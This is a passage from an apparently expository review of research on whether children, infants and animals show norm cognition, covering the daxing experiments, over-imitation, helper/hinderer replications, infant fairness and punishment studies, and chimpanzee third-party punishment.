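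The remaining possibility is that children respond to the mismatch between Max's words and his actions. Brandl and colleagues tested this by using toy figures to act out a story about a traffic light for 37 children aged three to five. In every version, a toy child said it would cross the road. It then crossed on green, crossed on red, or turned round and crossed the yard instead. No children protested when it crossed on green. Five (14%) said something when it crossed on red, and 15 (41%) when it crossed the yard.

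This shows that a mismatch alone can prompt children to comment, but it doesn't show that mismatch explains the daxing results. Only six of the 15 children used normative words, and another seven just described what they saw, as in "But that's not the road!" Brandl and colleagues also concede that children may regard doing what you say as a norm in itself. Perhaps more importantly, silence is poor evidence that a child doesn't know a rule. Nearly all the children (97%) had answered questions about the traffic-light rules correctly, yet hardly any commented when the toy figure crossed on red.

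Brandl and colleagues also reviewed the published experiments and judged which of their explanations each one left open, though they say these judgements are open to discussion. They include a 2011 experiment by Vaish and colleagues, in which a puppet announced that it would tear up another puppet's drawing and then did so. In the control condition, it tore up a blank sheet.

| Experiment | Disobedience | Inability | Mismatch |
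|---|---|---|---|
| Daxing (2008) | Open | Open | Open |
| Pretend carrots (2008) | Open | Open | Open |
| Rule tied to a place (2009) | Open | Open | Ruled out |
| Max and Henri (2012) | Open | Open | Ruled out |
| Defending a player against a critic (2013) | Open | Ruled out | Open |
| Torn drawing (2011) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Mismatch is the easiest of the three to deal with. In the experiment with Max and Henri, the puppet said only "These things, I have them now", which did not commit it to doing anything, and the children still protested.

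The table's entry on inability is probably too harsh on that experiment. Schmidt and colleagues point out that more than two-thirds of the children who protested against Max's play expressed clear disapproval, for example by telling on him to the experimenter ("Look, he's doing it wrongly!"). They also argue that if children simply preferred to help their own group, they should have favoured Max on the practical tasks too, where he obviously needed help, but they didn't. The warm-up can't fully explain the result either, since Rakoczy found the same pattern in the pretend game without encouraging children to intervene beforehand.

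It is harder to rule out that the children were objecting to disobedience, because an adult demonstrates the game in all these experiments. If they were defending her authority, they should arguably have objected to Henri too, but they may have thought that she could give orders only to her own group. Evidence from another task suggests that adult authority is not essential. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (2021), children aged three and a half chose items for a pretend tea party and then heard somebody recommend different ones. Whether the speaker was an adult or another child, the children gave up their own choice more often when told that people always use the alternative than when told that it was the speaker's favourite. But the experiment measured conformity, and children may correct people for other reasons.

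None of the three explanations fits the experiment with the torn drawing. No adult had laid down a rule, the puppet knew what it was doing, and it did what it had said it would do. Children still protested more when it destroyed the drawing than when it destroyed the blank sheet. Sympathy for the drawing's owner could explain this, just as it could explain the gorilla's care for the boy who fell into her enclosure. The game experiments avoid that problem because a wrong move hurts nobody. But none of these experiments alone rules out both sympathy and all three of Brandl and colleagues' explanations.

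### Is a wrong move a broken norm?

Brinck (2015) thinks the games in these experiments test the wrong thing, as she argues in *Understanding social norms and constitutive rules*. Some facts hold only because people agree to treat something in a certain way, as when a piece of paper counts as money. The philosopher John Searle calls these institutional facts, and calls the rules that create them constitutive rules. "Pushing the block with the bat counts as daxing" is one such rule. Brinck argues that it defines daxing without obliging anybody to do anything, so a child could understand it without any idea of a norm.

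Brinck illustrates the difference with football. A player who says he is going to score and then sits down behind the ball has failed to score, rather than scored in a forbidden way, and the others may want to explain to him what scoring is. A player who knocks the goalkeeper over while kicking the ball into the net has broken a norm. In Brinck's view, Max is like the player who sits down, and the children are informing him. Brinck adds that in the videos the children first try to help, and become angry only when Max keeps ignoring them. Brinck also takes the three-year-olds' impersonal wording as a sign that they are explaining a definition, the opposite of Tomasello's reading.

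This interpretation fits the daxing game, in which the adult had just defined a new word, but it fits the experiment with Max and Henri less well. In the follow-up to that experiment, the adult said nothing that defined a game, so it is unclear what Max could have misunderstood. Brinck suggests that children corrected Max more because they felt a bond with him and wanted him to be able to play. That might explain why they taught him, but it less naturally explains why they told on him. The line between defining and requiring is also less sharp than Brinck needs. In Hart's account, chess players who criticise each other's wrong moves are a standard example of people sharing a rule, even though the rules of chess also define the game.

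Brinck proposes a better test, in which Max would dax correctly but in an unacceptable manner, for instance behind a curtain or so violently that he might hurt the other players. Children who care only about what counts as daxing should not protest. If Max were violent, sympathy for the other players could again explain any protest, so the curtain seems the better choice, provided that the children have first learned that people dax together.

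A child may also say "This is wrong" only because she is annoyed that something unexpected has happened, as Brandl and colleagues point out. On Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, she would also have to realise that people expect one another to follow the rule, and the protests don't show that she does. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, likewise thinks that enforcement in early childhood depends on general learning processes found in many animals, and that the ability to think in terms of rules develops gradually until adulthood. The experiment with Max and Henri doesn't settle whether children are objecting to a broken rule or just reacting to something unexpected, because a child who expects members of her own group to act alike would be more surprised by Max than by Henri.

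### Repeat studies and other societies

Later studies have found similar rates of protest. Brandl and colleagues acted out the daxing game with toy figures for 32 children aged three to five, and 47% of the children protested in normative terms. *How to Dax* (Paulus, 2017) tested 82 German children, with an average age of just over five, on two of the original games. The children protested in some way in half of the tasks, and in normative terms in about a third. But both studies used only the condition in which the puppet makes a mistake, so they support the original rate of protest but don't test the difference between conditions, on which the argument depends. Much of the evidence for that difference comes from overlapping teams around Rakoczy and Tomasello.

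It is also unclear why so many children say nothing. Rakoczy and colleagues suspected shyness, since children who had spoken up in the warm-up tasks were more likely to protest later. Paulus checked this against teachers' ratings and found no link between protest and shyness, age or language ability. It may matter more who the offender is. Rakoczy chose a puppet because children in pilot studies were reluctant to criticise adults, and had the experimenter turn away so that the children wouldn't leave the matter to her. In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* (2021), the offender was an adult, and only 16 of 46 children protested openly. Of the 30 who kept quiet, 17 looked uncomfortable, uneasy or angry.

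Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, replaced the puppet with another child. They tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, including city children in Argentina, Germany and India, and rural groups in Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina. The children learned from a video to sort blocks by colour or by shape. Each observer then watched a child who had learned the same rule, followed by one who had learned the opposite rule. Observers intervened about three and a half times as often when the rules conflicted, and the average was higher in that condition in every society. This is good evidence that children outside European daycare centres also correct other players. It is weaker evidence of norm cognition than the daxing game, because the two players made different moves, and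 an observer might correct any move she didn't expect.

Hai||om children in Namibia, whose people lived as hunter-gatherers until recently, intervened most. Children in Leipzig, where Rakoczy and colleagues developed the daxing game, intervened least. The researchers had expected city children to intervene most and Hai||om children to intervene least or not at all.

The societies also differed in how children objected. Children in the three cities referred to the rule about as often as they gave orders like "Don't do it". In all five rural groups, orders were clearly more common, and Hai||om children relied more on actions and gestures than on words. Researchers who accept only normative vocabulary as evidence would therefore underestimate how much children in the rural groups enforce rules.

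## When children treat common behaviour as required

Young children often don't distinguish what people usually do from what people ought to do, which makes it harder to rule out surprise as the cause of their protests. Three-year-olds can take a stranger's single odd act as the way everyone has to do it, and older children disapprove of people who merely differ from their group. This is a problem for the criterion of sensitivity to what is required as opposed to what is common, because children who pass the protest tests might fail a strict version of it.

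### A rule from a single act

In the daxing game, an adult named the game and said which move was a mistake. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) left out all such language to see what three-year-olds would infer from the action alone. An adult did something new with some objects, either confidently, as though it were a familiar activity, or as though she were making it up. When she seemed confident, children later protested against a puppet that used the objects differently, even if she had not been teaching or talking to them. They protested less when she seemed to be improvising, but some still did.

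Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello extended this work in *Young children see a single action and infer a social norm* (2016). *Developing an understanding of normativity* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2018) describes one experiment, in which three-year-olds happened to see an adult they didn't know take some junk out of a rubbish bag and do something brief and pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. In another condition, the adult first said "Look!", and in a control condition the act looked like an accident. Afterwards, a puppet handled the junk slightly differently and got a similar result.

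Children objected to the puppet even though everything about the scene suggested that there was no rule. They did so whether or not the adult had said "Look!", unless the original act had looked accidental. In *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms* (2013), Rakoczy and Schmidt had already suggested calling this tendency "promiscuous normativity", modelled on "promiscuous teleology", children's habit of jumping to conclusions about what objects are for.

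The children had seen someone push a snail shell only once, so they can't have been counting how often people do it. The accident control also rules out that they object to any movement that differs from the last one they saw. But a child might expect people to repeat a deliberate act and not an accident, and so be surprised by the puppet only after the deliberate act. The experiment therefore shows that children generalise from a single example, but it doesn't fully establish that they infer what people ought to do.

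The inference is also more reasonable than it looks. There is an accepted way to do most of the things a three-year-old sees adults deliberately do with objects, such as holding a spoon or brushing teeth. Children are selective about whose acts they generalise from. In a 2010 study by Rakoczy and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds watched an adult and another child do the same game-like actions in different ways. The children who watched preferred to copy the adult, and then criticised a puppet that did the actions the other child's way but not one that did them the adult's way.

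Children seem to develop this tendency as they get older. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019), an adult showed 60 infants simple actions with toys. For half of them, she introduced each action as a game with a name. For the other half, she pretended to have come across the toys by chance. When a puppet then did something else, the infants who had learned a game corrected it more often. In a second experiment, infants also corrected the puppet more often when the adult had said "this is how we do it" than when she had presented the action as her own preference. But Schmidt and colleagues note that children under three don't seem to infer a rule from a single unexplained act. Children this young may need an adult to state the rule.

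### Hibbles and Glerks

Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) tested whether children also turn group patterns into rules. They invented two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways, such as the music they listened to or the toys they played with. Participants then judged individuals who either matched their group or didn't, such as a Hibble who played with the Glerks' toys. The participants were adults and children aged four to six, seven to nine or ten to thirteen.

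According to the University of Michigan's press release on the study, *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children in all three groups thought it was bad for an individual to depart from the group's habit. Their disapproval declined with age, and the adults did not share it. The effect was weaker when the habit belonged to an individual rather than a group. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, adds that the children justified their disapproval with phrases like "that's not allowed". Their only grounds for this were that the habit was common in the group.

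Whether adults disapprove of non-conformity in this task depends partly on where they grew up, so the decline with age may not simply reflect people growing out of a mistake. Roberts, Guo and colleagues (2017) report a replication in mainland China in *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally*. They tested children aged four to thirteen and adults aged 18 to 40. Chinese children also disapproved of individuals who didn't conform, and the younger ones did so more strongly than American children. Chinese adults rated non-conformity more negatively than conformity, while American adults did not, as Paulus and Schmidt point out in *The early development of the normative mind*.

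Other results suggest that the confusion extends beyond social life. Shtulman and Phillips (2017) asked children aged three to ten, and adults, about events that were impossible, improbable, unconventional or immoral. Preschoolers had trouble distinguishing violations of norms from violations of regularities. They judged physically unlikely events to be immoral, and immoral acts to be impossible.

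However, majority support doesn't always lead three-year-olds to treat a rule as binding. In another experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, a child and several puppets considered a rule for a game. If everyone agreed to it, children enforced it against those who broke it. If anyone dissented, even when 90% agreed, children treated the rule as binding on nobody, including those who had agreed to it.

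This is hard to reconcile with the view that children move straight from "most do it" to "one should do it". Agreeing to a rule is different from having a habit, and the children in this experiment were younger than those who judged the Hibbles, but the open dissent may also matter. A stranger pushing a snail shell and a group with its own music both look like settled ways of doing things, whereas a vote with a dissenter looks unsettled. If so, frequency matters to children mainly as a clue that a practice is settled. In the village with the well, a three-year-old might take the shore path as the rule, or might conclude from the few who came over the hill that there was no rule.

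### The normal and the ideal in adults

Adults also blend what is common with what is required, though usually less openly. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe (2017) studied this in *Normality*. Heyes describes an experiment, apparently theirs, in which adults saw examples of a fictional hunting tool called a "stagnar" in different lengths and learned how well each one worked for hunting. Their idea of a "normal" stagnar depended both on which lengths they had seen most and on which worked well.

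This shows that a single everyday concept can mix the frequent with the good. But the word "normal" encourages people to mix them, and adults who call a length normal could perhaps still say which length was most common and which was best. The experiment also counts a stagnar as good if it is useful for hunting, which isn't a matter of duty. It is therefore stronger evidence about how people think of typical things than about how they think of obligations.

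*Rethinking Norm Psychology* also cites a survey in 30 European countries about questionable behaviour such as casual sex and paying cash to avoid tax. People who thought such behaviour was more common also thought it more justifiable. This evidence is closer to social norms, but it is only a correlation. People who see nothing wrong with paying cash to avoid tax may do it themselves, know others who do, and so think it common.

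Tworek and Cimpian argue that both children and adults tend to explain a regularity by the nature of the things involved and overlook history or accident. For example, someone who wonders why people give roses on Valentine's Day may answer that roses are beautiful. That reason makes giving roses seem good, so the custom starts to look like what people ought to do. Five studies with 629 children and adults gave results consistent with this account.

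On this view, the step from "is" to "ought" comes from a general habit of explanation and doesn't depend on any thought about rules or enforcement. That would fit another finding Heyes mentions, that children and adults also disapprove of animals that are untypical of their species, even though a bird that behaves unlike other birds hasn't broken an agreement. Some of the disapproval of the odd Hibble may be of the same kind, although "that's not allowed" would be a strange thing to say about a bird.

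Heyes cites people's tendency to blend what is common with what is required as evidence against Sripada and Stich's theory of an inborn norm system. If that system's database held only rules, information about what is common might mislead small children or adults in a hurry, but it should not keep influencing people's considered judgments throughout life.

A defender of the theory could reply that a tendency to err towards seeing rules might have served our ancestors well, because a newcomer who mistakes a habit for a rule wastes some effort, while one who mistakes a rule for a habit gets punished. Heyes calls this a fudge unless someone specifies the conditions in which the error helped and shows that people still make it in similar conditions, which seems a fair demand. But children's tendency to treat common behaviour as required is awkward only for a theory that says norm learning is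 separate from other learning, and one could believe in an inborn motive to enforce norms without believing that.

### What failing a strict test would mean

A strict test would require a subject to object when someone breaks a rule but not when someone merely departs from a habit. Many four-year-olds and some adults would fail it, but that would not mean they have no norm cognition, since other experiments show that children can make the distinction. The three-year-olds who watched Max building with blocks, for example, objected mainly when he had said he would dax. Orvell, Kross and Gelman (2017) found that preschoolers can use the general "you" ("you do it like this") in a way that distinguishes norms from preferences.

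A fairer test compares a child's objections to breaking a habit with her objections to breaking an enforced rule. Suppose a child in the village sees ten people come over the hill and ten leave the lid off the well. She objects to four of the hill-walkers and nine of those who leave the lid off. She fails the strict test because she objected to some of the hill-walkers. But coming over the hill is the rarer act, so if she were only reacting to surprise, she should have objected to it more often. Her objecting to it less often is evidence that she has noticed what the village enforces, even though she also treats a habit as something of a rule. None of the experiments with Hibbles, snail shells or votes compared a common behaviour that nobody enforces with a rarer one that people do enforce, so they can't show how children would do on this test.

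The comparison also separates two kinds of failure that a strict test would score alike. A child who sees rules everywhere objects too often but does treat some acts as wrong, whereas a learner that tracks only frequencies treats nothing as wrong, even when an act surprises it. One way to tell them apart is to have people keep breaking the pattern. The frequency learner should adjust its expectations at the same rate whatever the source of the pattern, but children apparently don't. Butler and colleagues (2015) found that children held on to a convention more firmly despite counter-evidence when an adult had taught it to them than when they had only seen an adult follow it. This doesn't prove that they regard the convention as binding, since they may think that a teacher is better informed.

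It would be odd for such tests to require an ape, an infant or a language model to distinguish common behaviour from required behaviour more clearly than human adults do.

### Over-imitation

Children also seem to find rules where there are none when they over-imitate, which means copying parts of a demonstrated action that do nothing towards its goal. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the usual procedure. An adult uses two actions to get a reward out of an apparatus, but only one is needed. For example, the adult might tap the lid of a box with a stick and then open the door. When the child has a turn, the child usually does both. In some experiments, a puppet then skips the unneeded action, and the researchers record whether the child objects.

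Children over-imitate more as they get older, according to Speidel and colleagues (2021), whereas their disapproval of the odd Hibble declined with age. So the two effects probably don't come from a single tendency that children outgrow. However, the rise in over-imitation is hard to interpret, since useless steps make a sequence longer and harder to remember, and younger children may leave steps out because they forget them.

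The early explanation was that children make a causal mistake. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) thought that seeing an adult deliberately tap the box leads children to believe that the tap helps open it. This belief can be reasonable, because adults showing a child how something works don't normally include steps for no reason. On this account, over-imitation is evidence of how children learn cause and effect, but not evidence about norms.

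Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) argued instead that children learn a norm. According to Rakoczy and Schmidt's summary of the evidence, children often know that the step does nothing, but copy it because they assume it belongs to a conventional activity, much as a guest at an unfamiliar dinner might wait for a toast before drinking.

The two accounts seem to predict different reactions when someone else leaves the step out. Kenward (2012) found that three- and five-year-olds protested when a puppet did so, which goes beyond copying and is what the norm account predicts. But the protest doesn't show which account is right, because children also correct practical mistakes, as they did when Max failed to get a music box to play. Dahl and Schmidt (2017) even found that preschoolers, unlike adults, think people ought to use effective means regardless of what they want. A child who wrongly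 believed that tapping opens the box would therefore also have a reason to protest.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found a better way to separate the accounts. They showed three- and five-year-olds a sequence with useless steps and varied only how the adult presented it. Sometimes she introduced it as a conventional activity ("This game is called Daxing!"), and sometimes she emphasised the result, such as ringing some bells. Children criticised a puppet for leaving out the useless steps more often when they had learned the sequence as a game. If they had criticised the puppet because they thought the steps helped to ring the bells, they should have done so at least as often when the adult emphasised the ringing.

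*Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* mentions studies in which children copied somebody's way of making a necklace more faithfully when an adult's wording suggested a convention than when it suggested a practical task.

### When copying has a cost

Over-imitation would be poor evidence of anything except copying if children copied everything an adult did. To test whether they do, Keupp and colleagues (2016), in *Rational over-imitation*, showed preschoolers a sequence in which the useless step destroyed something that belonged to an adult. Children copied the step less when it did such damage. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, the children also criticised a puppet more when the useless actions caused harm. Keupp and colleagues (2015) had found that children criticised a puppet less for leaving out useless steps in a new context.

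The three experiments bear on the causal and norm accounts to different degrees.

| What changed | If children think the step works | If children think it is part of a convention | What children did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult stresses the game, not the result | No more criticism of leaving it out | More criticism | Criticised more |
| Puppet acts in a new context | As much criticism, if the step should still work there | Less criticism, if the convention doesn't apply there | Criticised less |
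| The step destroys somebody's property | Less copying, if the reward isn't worth the damage | Less copying, if not breaking things matters more | Copied less |

The experiment in which copying meant breaking something is the clearest evidence against automatic copying, but both accounts can explain its result. A child who believed she had to break something to get the reward might still choose not to break it. The difference between the game and the bells is much harder for the causal account to explain.

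Selectivity is more informative than the amount of copying, because a high rate of copying fits several explanations. A child can copy a useless step because she thinks it works, wants to please the adult, enjoys it, or thinks that is how one does it. A language model can repeat a useless step simply by continuing a pattern in its text. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by finding the conditions in which the copying stops, and they need to test conditions where the explanations predict different things.

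Selective copying is not always evidence of a norm. A child who stops copying when it would break an adult's belongings may think a second norm overrides the first, but she may also feel sorry for the owner or fear getting into trouble. The children's criticism of the puppet makes fear less likely, but sympathy would explain both their restraint and their criticism. A test in which only the child would lose something by copying, such as some of her own stickers, would avoid this problem. It would show how much she is willing to give up to do things the accepted way, though not that she follows a norm.

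## Looking, choice and punishment in infants who cannot yet speak

Three-year-olds have heard a lot of talk about what people should and shouldn't do, and their protests may partly repeat it. Babies under a year old have had far less chance to learn norms this way, so if they reacted to wrongdoing as adults do, explicit moral teaching probably wouldn't be the cause. Researchers study these babies by observing where they look and what they reach for.

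### What a look or a reach can show

In a forced-choice experiment, a baby watches two characters behave differently, and an experimenter then offers both to see which the baby reaches for. With babies too young to reach, researchers compare how long they look at each character. If most babies pick the same character, whatever its colour or side, they probably prefer it because of what it did. But a baby may pick the kinder character because it likes that character, dislikes the other, or finds the kinder one slightly more interesting, and none of these reasons requires the baby to think that anyone did wrong.

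The other main method measures surprise. Babies tend to look longer at events they did not expect, so researchers show them different outcomes and time how long they look at each. In *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025) explain that such studies need controls for simpler causes of long looks, such as how familiar or symmetrical a scene is. Researchers interpret longer looking as liking in one kind of experiment and as surprise in the other, based only on how the experiment is set up.

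A baby might like a character, expect a certain act, or hold others to a standard. Only the last is norm cognition, because it means treating an act as wrong even when the baby expected it and does not dislike whoever did it.

### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. One character, the helper, then pushed the climber up, and another, the hinderer, pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. The ten-month-olds also looked longer when the climber later approached the hinderer, as though this surprised them, but the six-month-olds did not. So the younger babies seemed to prefer the helper without expecting the climber to prefer it too.

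Other laboratories had trouble repeating such results. In a related study from 2011, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that had helped another puppet open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to replicate this. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used the hill scenario again with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

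The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues report its fourth project in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*. They tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories on five continents, and their final sample included 567 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months. The researchers registered their plan in advance and used a standard version of the hill scene. They also showed some babies a version in which the characters pushed an inanimate object, to check whether any preference depended on social information. Of the babies who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. With the inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

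In the original study, 26 of 28 babies (93%) chose the helper. A preference close to that strong should have been obvious in a sample this large, so the hill experiment no longer supports the claim that babies in their first year generally prefer helpers. They could still have a much weaker preference, or develop one later. The 451 babies missing from the analysis are a weakness, but they would have to differ greatly from the rest for the original figure to hold.

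Proponents reply that the hill scene is only one of many. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, cite two analyses that pool many experiments, including failed ones, and still find that infants prefer prosocial characters. However, one of the two dates from 2018, before the ManyBabies result.

Woo and colleagues' better reply is a new experiment, run over video calls with 24 babies. A toy bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always rolled it back while another always ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared on screen, 22 of the 24 babies looked longer at the helper, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6 for the hinderer. This is a strong result for a small sample, but it does not contradict ManyBabies, which tested younger babies and measured reaching rather than looking.

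The preference was also fragile. In a second experiment, one rabbit acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once. Only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more, and they did not look reliably longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour. When the inconsistent act came first, Woo and colleagues found no evidence of a preference. Someone who held the rabbits to a standard should object to a single theft, even by a rabbit that usually helps.

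*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a 2026 review of the ManyBabies projects, concludes that some infant findings replicate well and others don't, and that larger samples alone can't fix the limits of current methods. For example, running the hill experiment with more babies would show more precisely how often they reach for the helper, but not why.

### Five-day-old babies

Even six-month-olds have seen many people help each other, so Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested five-day-old babies in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*. The babies saw two looping videos side by side, both showing plain grey balls. In one experiment, a ball either approached another ball or moved away from it. In the next, a ball tried to get up a slope, and another ball pushed it either to the top or to the bottom.

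On average, the newborns looked at the approaching ball for 44.5 seconds and the avoiding one for 25.1, and they watched helping for 45.6 seconds and hindering for 30.1. In each experiment, 14 of 18 babies looked longer at the friendlier video. Other newborns saw similar videos in which one of the balls never moved by itself, and they showed no overall preference. In a repeat of the helping experiment, 14 of 18 babies again looked longer at helping. The repeat had no inert-ball control because the lead researcher was changing universities and lost access to newborns.

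Babies this young can hardly have learned the difference from experience. It is less clear what they preferred. They were choosing between events, so the experiment doesn't show that they liked the helper. They may have preferred to watch a ball continue in the direction it had first tried to go, and the control can't exclude this, because an inert ball doesn't try to go anywhere. Geraci and colleagues leave open whether babies' earliest responses are moral. The University of British Columbia was less careful in its press statement, *Kindness counts*, announcing that newborns "already seem to prefer nice behaviours".

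### Fair shares

Research on fairness mostly measures surprise. Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012) showed 19-month-olds an adult handing out two toys to two lively giraffe puppets. The toddlers looked longer when one giraffe got both toys than when each got one. The difference disappeared when the giraffes were lifeless, or when the adult only uncovered toys that were already there, so the symmetry of the scene can't explain the result. The toddlers seem to have had an expectation about how people divide things between others.

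In another experiment by the same team, an adult told two people to tidy up and later rewarded them equally, although only one had done the work. Slightly older toddlers looked longer at this, but not when the adult couldn't have known who had worked, so they evidently took account of what she knew.

Surian and colleagues also review work with babies younger than nineteen months, who have had less time to see adults share things out and hear them talk about it. Ten-month-olds looked longer when somebody rewarded an unfair distributor, but only if that person had seen the unfair division. Four- and nine-month-olds preferred a character that had tried to divide things equally, even though it failed.

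Toddlers don't always expect equality. They expect a distributor to favour its own group when there isn't enough for everyone. They also look longer when a distributor gives more to a subordinate than to a dominant character, which may mean they expect the strong to get more. If we credit them with a standard of fairness because equal shares don't surprise them, it would be strange not to credit them with a standard of favouring the strong on the same kind of evidence.

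Another result shows more directly that infants' looking times reflect their predictions. Ten-month-olds who had seen someone help expected her to divide things fairly, but those who had seen her hinder someone did not. A demand for equal shares would have applied to her in both cases. The infants may have had such a demand too, but looking times can't reveal it.

Such results also do not prove that babies judge character. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, a 2026 study, considers the alternative that babies use helping to work out who cares about whom. A baby who sees one puppet help another might conclude only that the two are close. That explanation works less well when babies also expect the helper to treat strangers in a particular way, as in several of the fairness studies.

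### Crushing the aggressor

In all these experiments the babies could only watch or choose. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) gave eight-month-olds a way to punish. An eye tracker followed each baby's gaze, and when the baby looked at an object on the screen for half a second, a stone fell on the object and crushed it.

Each baby first had ten practice rounds with coloured balls. Two shapes with eyes then appeared side by side, and in each of ten more rounds a stone crushed whichever one the baby looked at. The baby then saw three showings of a 20-second film in which one shape chased and hit the other. In ten final rounds, the researchers tested whether the baby looked at the aggressor more often than before the film.

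In the first experiment, the babies' odds of looking at the aggressor rather than the victim rose by a factor of 2.1. In an exact repeat with new babies, they rose by a factor of 2.4. For a baby who had looked at both shapes equally, the chance of looking at the aggressor would rise from 50% to about 68% in the first experiment and 70% in the repeat. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 1.1 to 4.2 and 1.4 to 4.2.

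Kanakogi and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor here is how many times better the data fit a change in looking than no change, so a factor below one favours no change. Each experiment had 24 babies.

| Experiment | Explanation it tests | Bayes factor for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 2.5 |
| Exact repeat | | 24.4 |
| Objects land softly and crush nothing | Babies just like looking at the aggressor | 0.27 |
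| The stone hits the shape they look at only half the time | Babies merely expect the aggressor to be crushed | 0.25 |
| Shapes have no proper eyes and don't move by themselves | Babies look at whatever causes a collision | 0.60 |

So the original experiment was weak evidence on its own, and most of the support comes from the repeat. The controls also vary in strength. Finding an effect in one experiment but not in another doesn't prove that the two differ, so Kanakogi and colleagues also compared the size of the changes directly. The rise in the repeat was clearly larger than the change in the controls with soft objects and with the unreliable stone, while the rise in the original was clearly larger only than the change in the control with the unreliable stone. Neither rise differed clearly from the change in the control with lifeless shapes, so the babies may have been responding to a physical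 collision. The researchers suspect that some babies still saw those shapes as alive.

The samples were also small. Kanakogi and colleagues later ran a simulation, which showed that 24 babies were too few to reliably detect an effect of the expected size unless the babies varied little. They analysed 120 babies and excluded another 64, about half of them for looking almost entirely at one side of the screen.

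Even if the effect is real, it may not be punishment. Kanakogi and colleagues mention that babies might want equal treatment, so that if one shape has been hit, the other should be hit too. The researchers also don't know whether the babies were aware of punishing anyone.

Dislike is a simpler explanation. In *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants* (2013), Kanakogi and another team found that ten-month-olds prefer the victim of such an attack to the aggressor. A baby who dislikes the aggressor may enjoy seeing it crushed, or may want it gone, without thinking that it broke a rule. The soft objects don't rule this out, because a soft object can't punish the aggressor or give a spiteful baby the crushing it would enjoy. A better control would use a shape that babies disliked even though it had harmed no one. If they crushed it as often as they crushed the aggressor, dislike would be enough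 to explain the original result.

The experiment weakens one common explanation of why human bystanders punish, since eight-month-olds are unlikely to be building a reputation. However, the infants needed only a glance to punish, and they gave up nothing by doing so.

### Do any of these babies hold others to a standard?

Surian and colleagues think babies may have an early, possibly innate concept of justice, which includes a sense of obligation. They acknowledge that obligation is very hard to test in babies, and that preferring fair characters or expecting equal shares is not the same as feeling that people owe each other fairness. Their initial evidence is that babies connect good and bad conduct with praise, scolding, reward and punishment. In *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents* (2014), for example, ten-month-olds responded differently depending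 on whether a third character harmed a fair or an unfair one.

Such findings show that babies connect how someone behaves with how others treat them. But a baby can learn or expect that unfair characters get scolded without thinking that the characters deserve it. The learner in the village with the well who cared only about sanctions also knew who would be shunned. Other psychologists doubt that evolution could have supplied a concept of justice. Susan Carey groups justice with electrons and the number 3,462,179 as things that no inborn detector picks out.

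The helper studies show at most that infants like helpers, and the fairness studies are good evidence that infants have expectations about fairness. The gaze experiment comes closest to showing that infants hold a standard, because the babies did something to the offender rather than only adjusting their predictions. It doesn't establish this, however, because dislike could also explain the result. These studies therefore can't establish that norm cognition develops without moral talk, although the newborn results suggest that some of the attention to others that it builds on may be unlearned.

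A more informative experiment would adapt the gaze method to a harmless convention. Babies would watch a group of shapes perform a pointless action, then see one member of the group and one outsider omit it, and could drop the stone on either by looking at it. If they chose the member, neither sympathy for a victim nor a general dislike of outsiders could explain the choice, though they might still be reacting to a broken habit. The youngest children so far to show anything similar are the 18-month-olds who corrected how a puppet played a game, and by that age they had heard adults say "no" many times.

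## Punishment, teaching and conformity in animals

Animals can't follow moral talk, so if they punish offenders on behalf of others, teach one another or keep to local customs, they didn't learn to do so by hearing about right and wrong. Their interactions also involve things that matter to them, such as food and rank, whereas a baby in a gaze experiment only looks at shapes on a screen. But an animal that makes others behave usually gains from it, so its motives are hard to identify.

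### Thief, victim and bystander

Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, tried to remove that gain. National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged* describes the set-up. Thirteen chimpanzees took turns as victim, thief and bystander, in three cages around a central space where they could see but not touch one another. A transparent box in the middle held food, which the victim could bring down to the bottom by moving five sliders. The experimenter then opened one flap that let the victim reach the food and another that gave the thief a rope to drag it away.

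The bystander could respond by pulling a different rope. This released a trapdoor just outside the thief's cage, and the stolen food dropped out of reach. The bystander couldn't get the food itself, so opening the trapdoor could only make the thief lose it. In a comparison condition, the experimenter, rather than another chimpanzee, took the food away.

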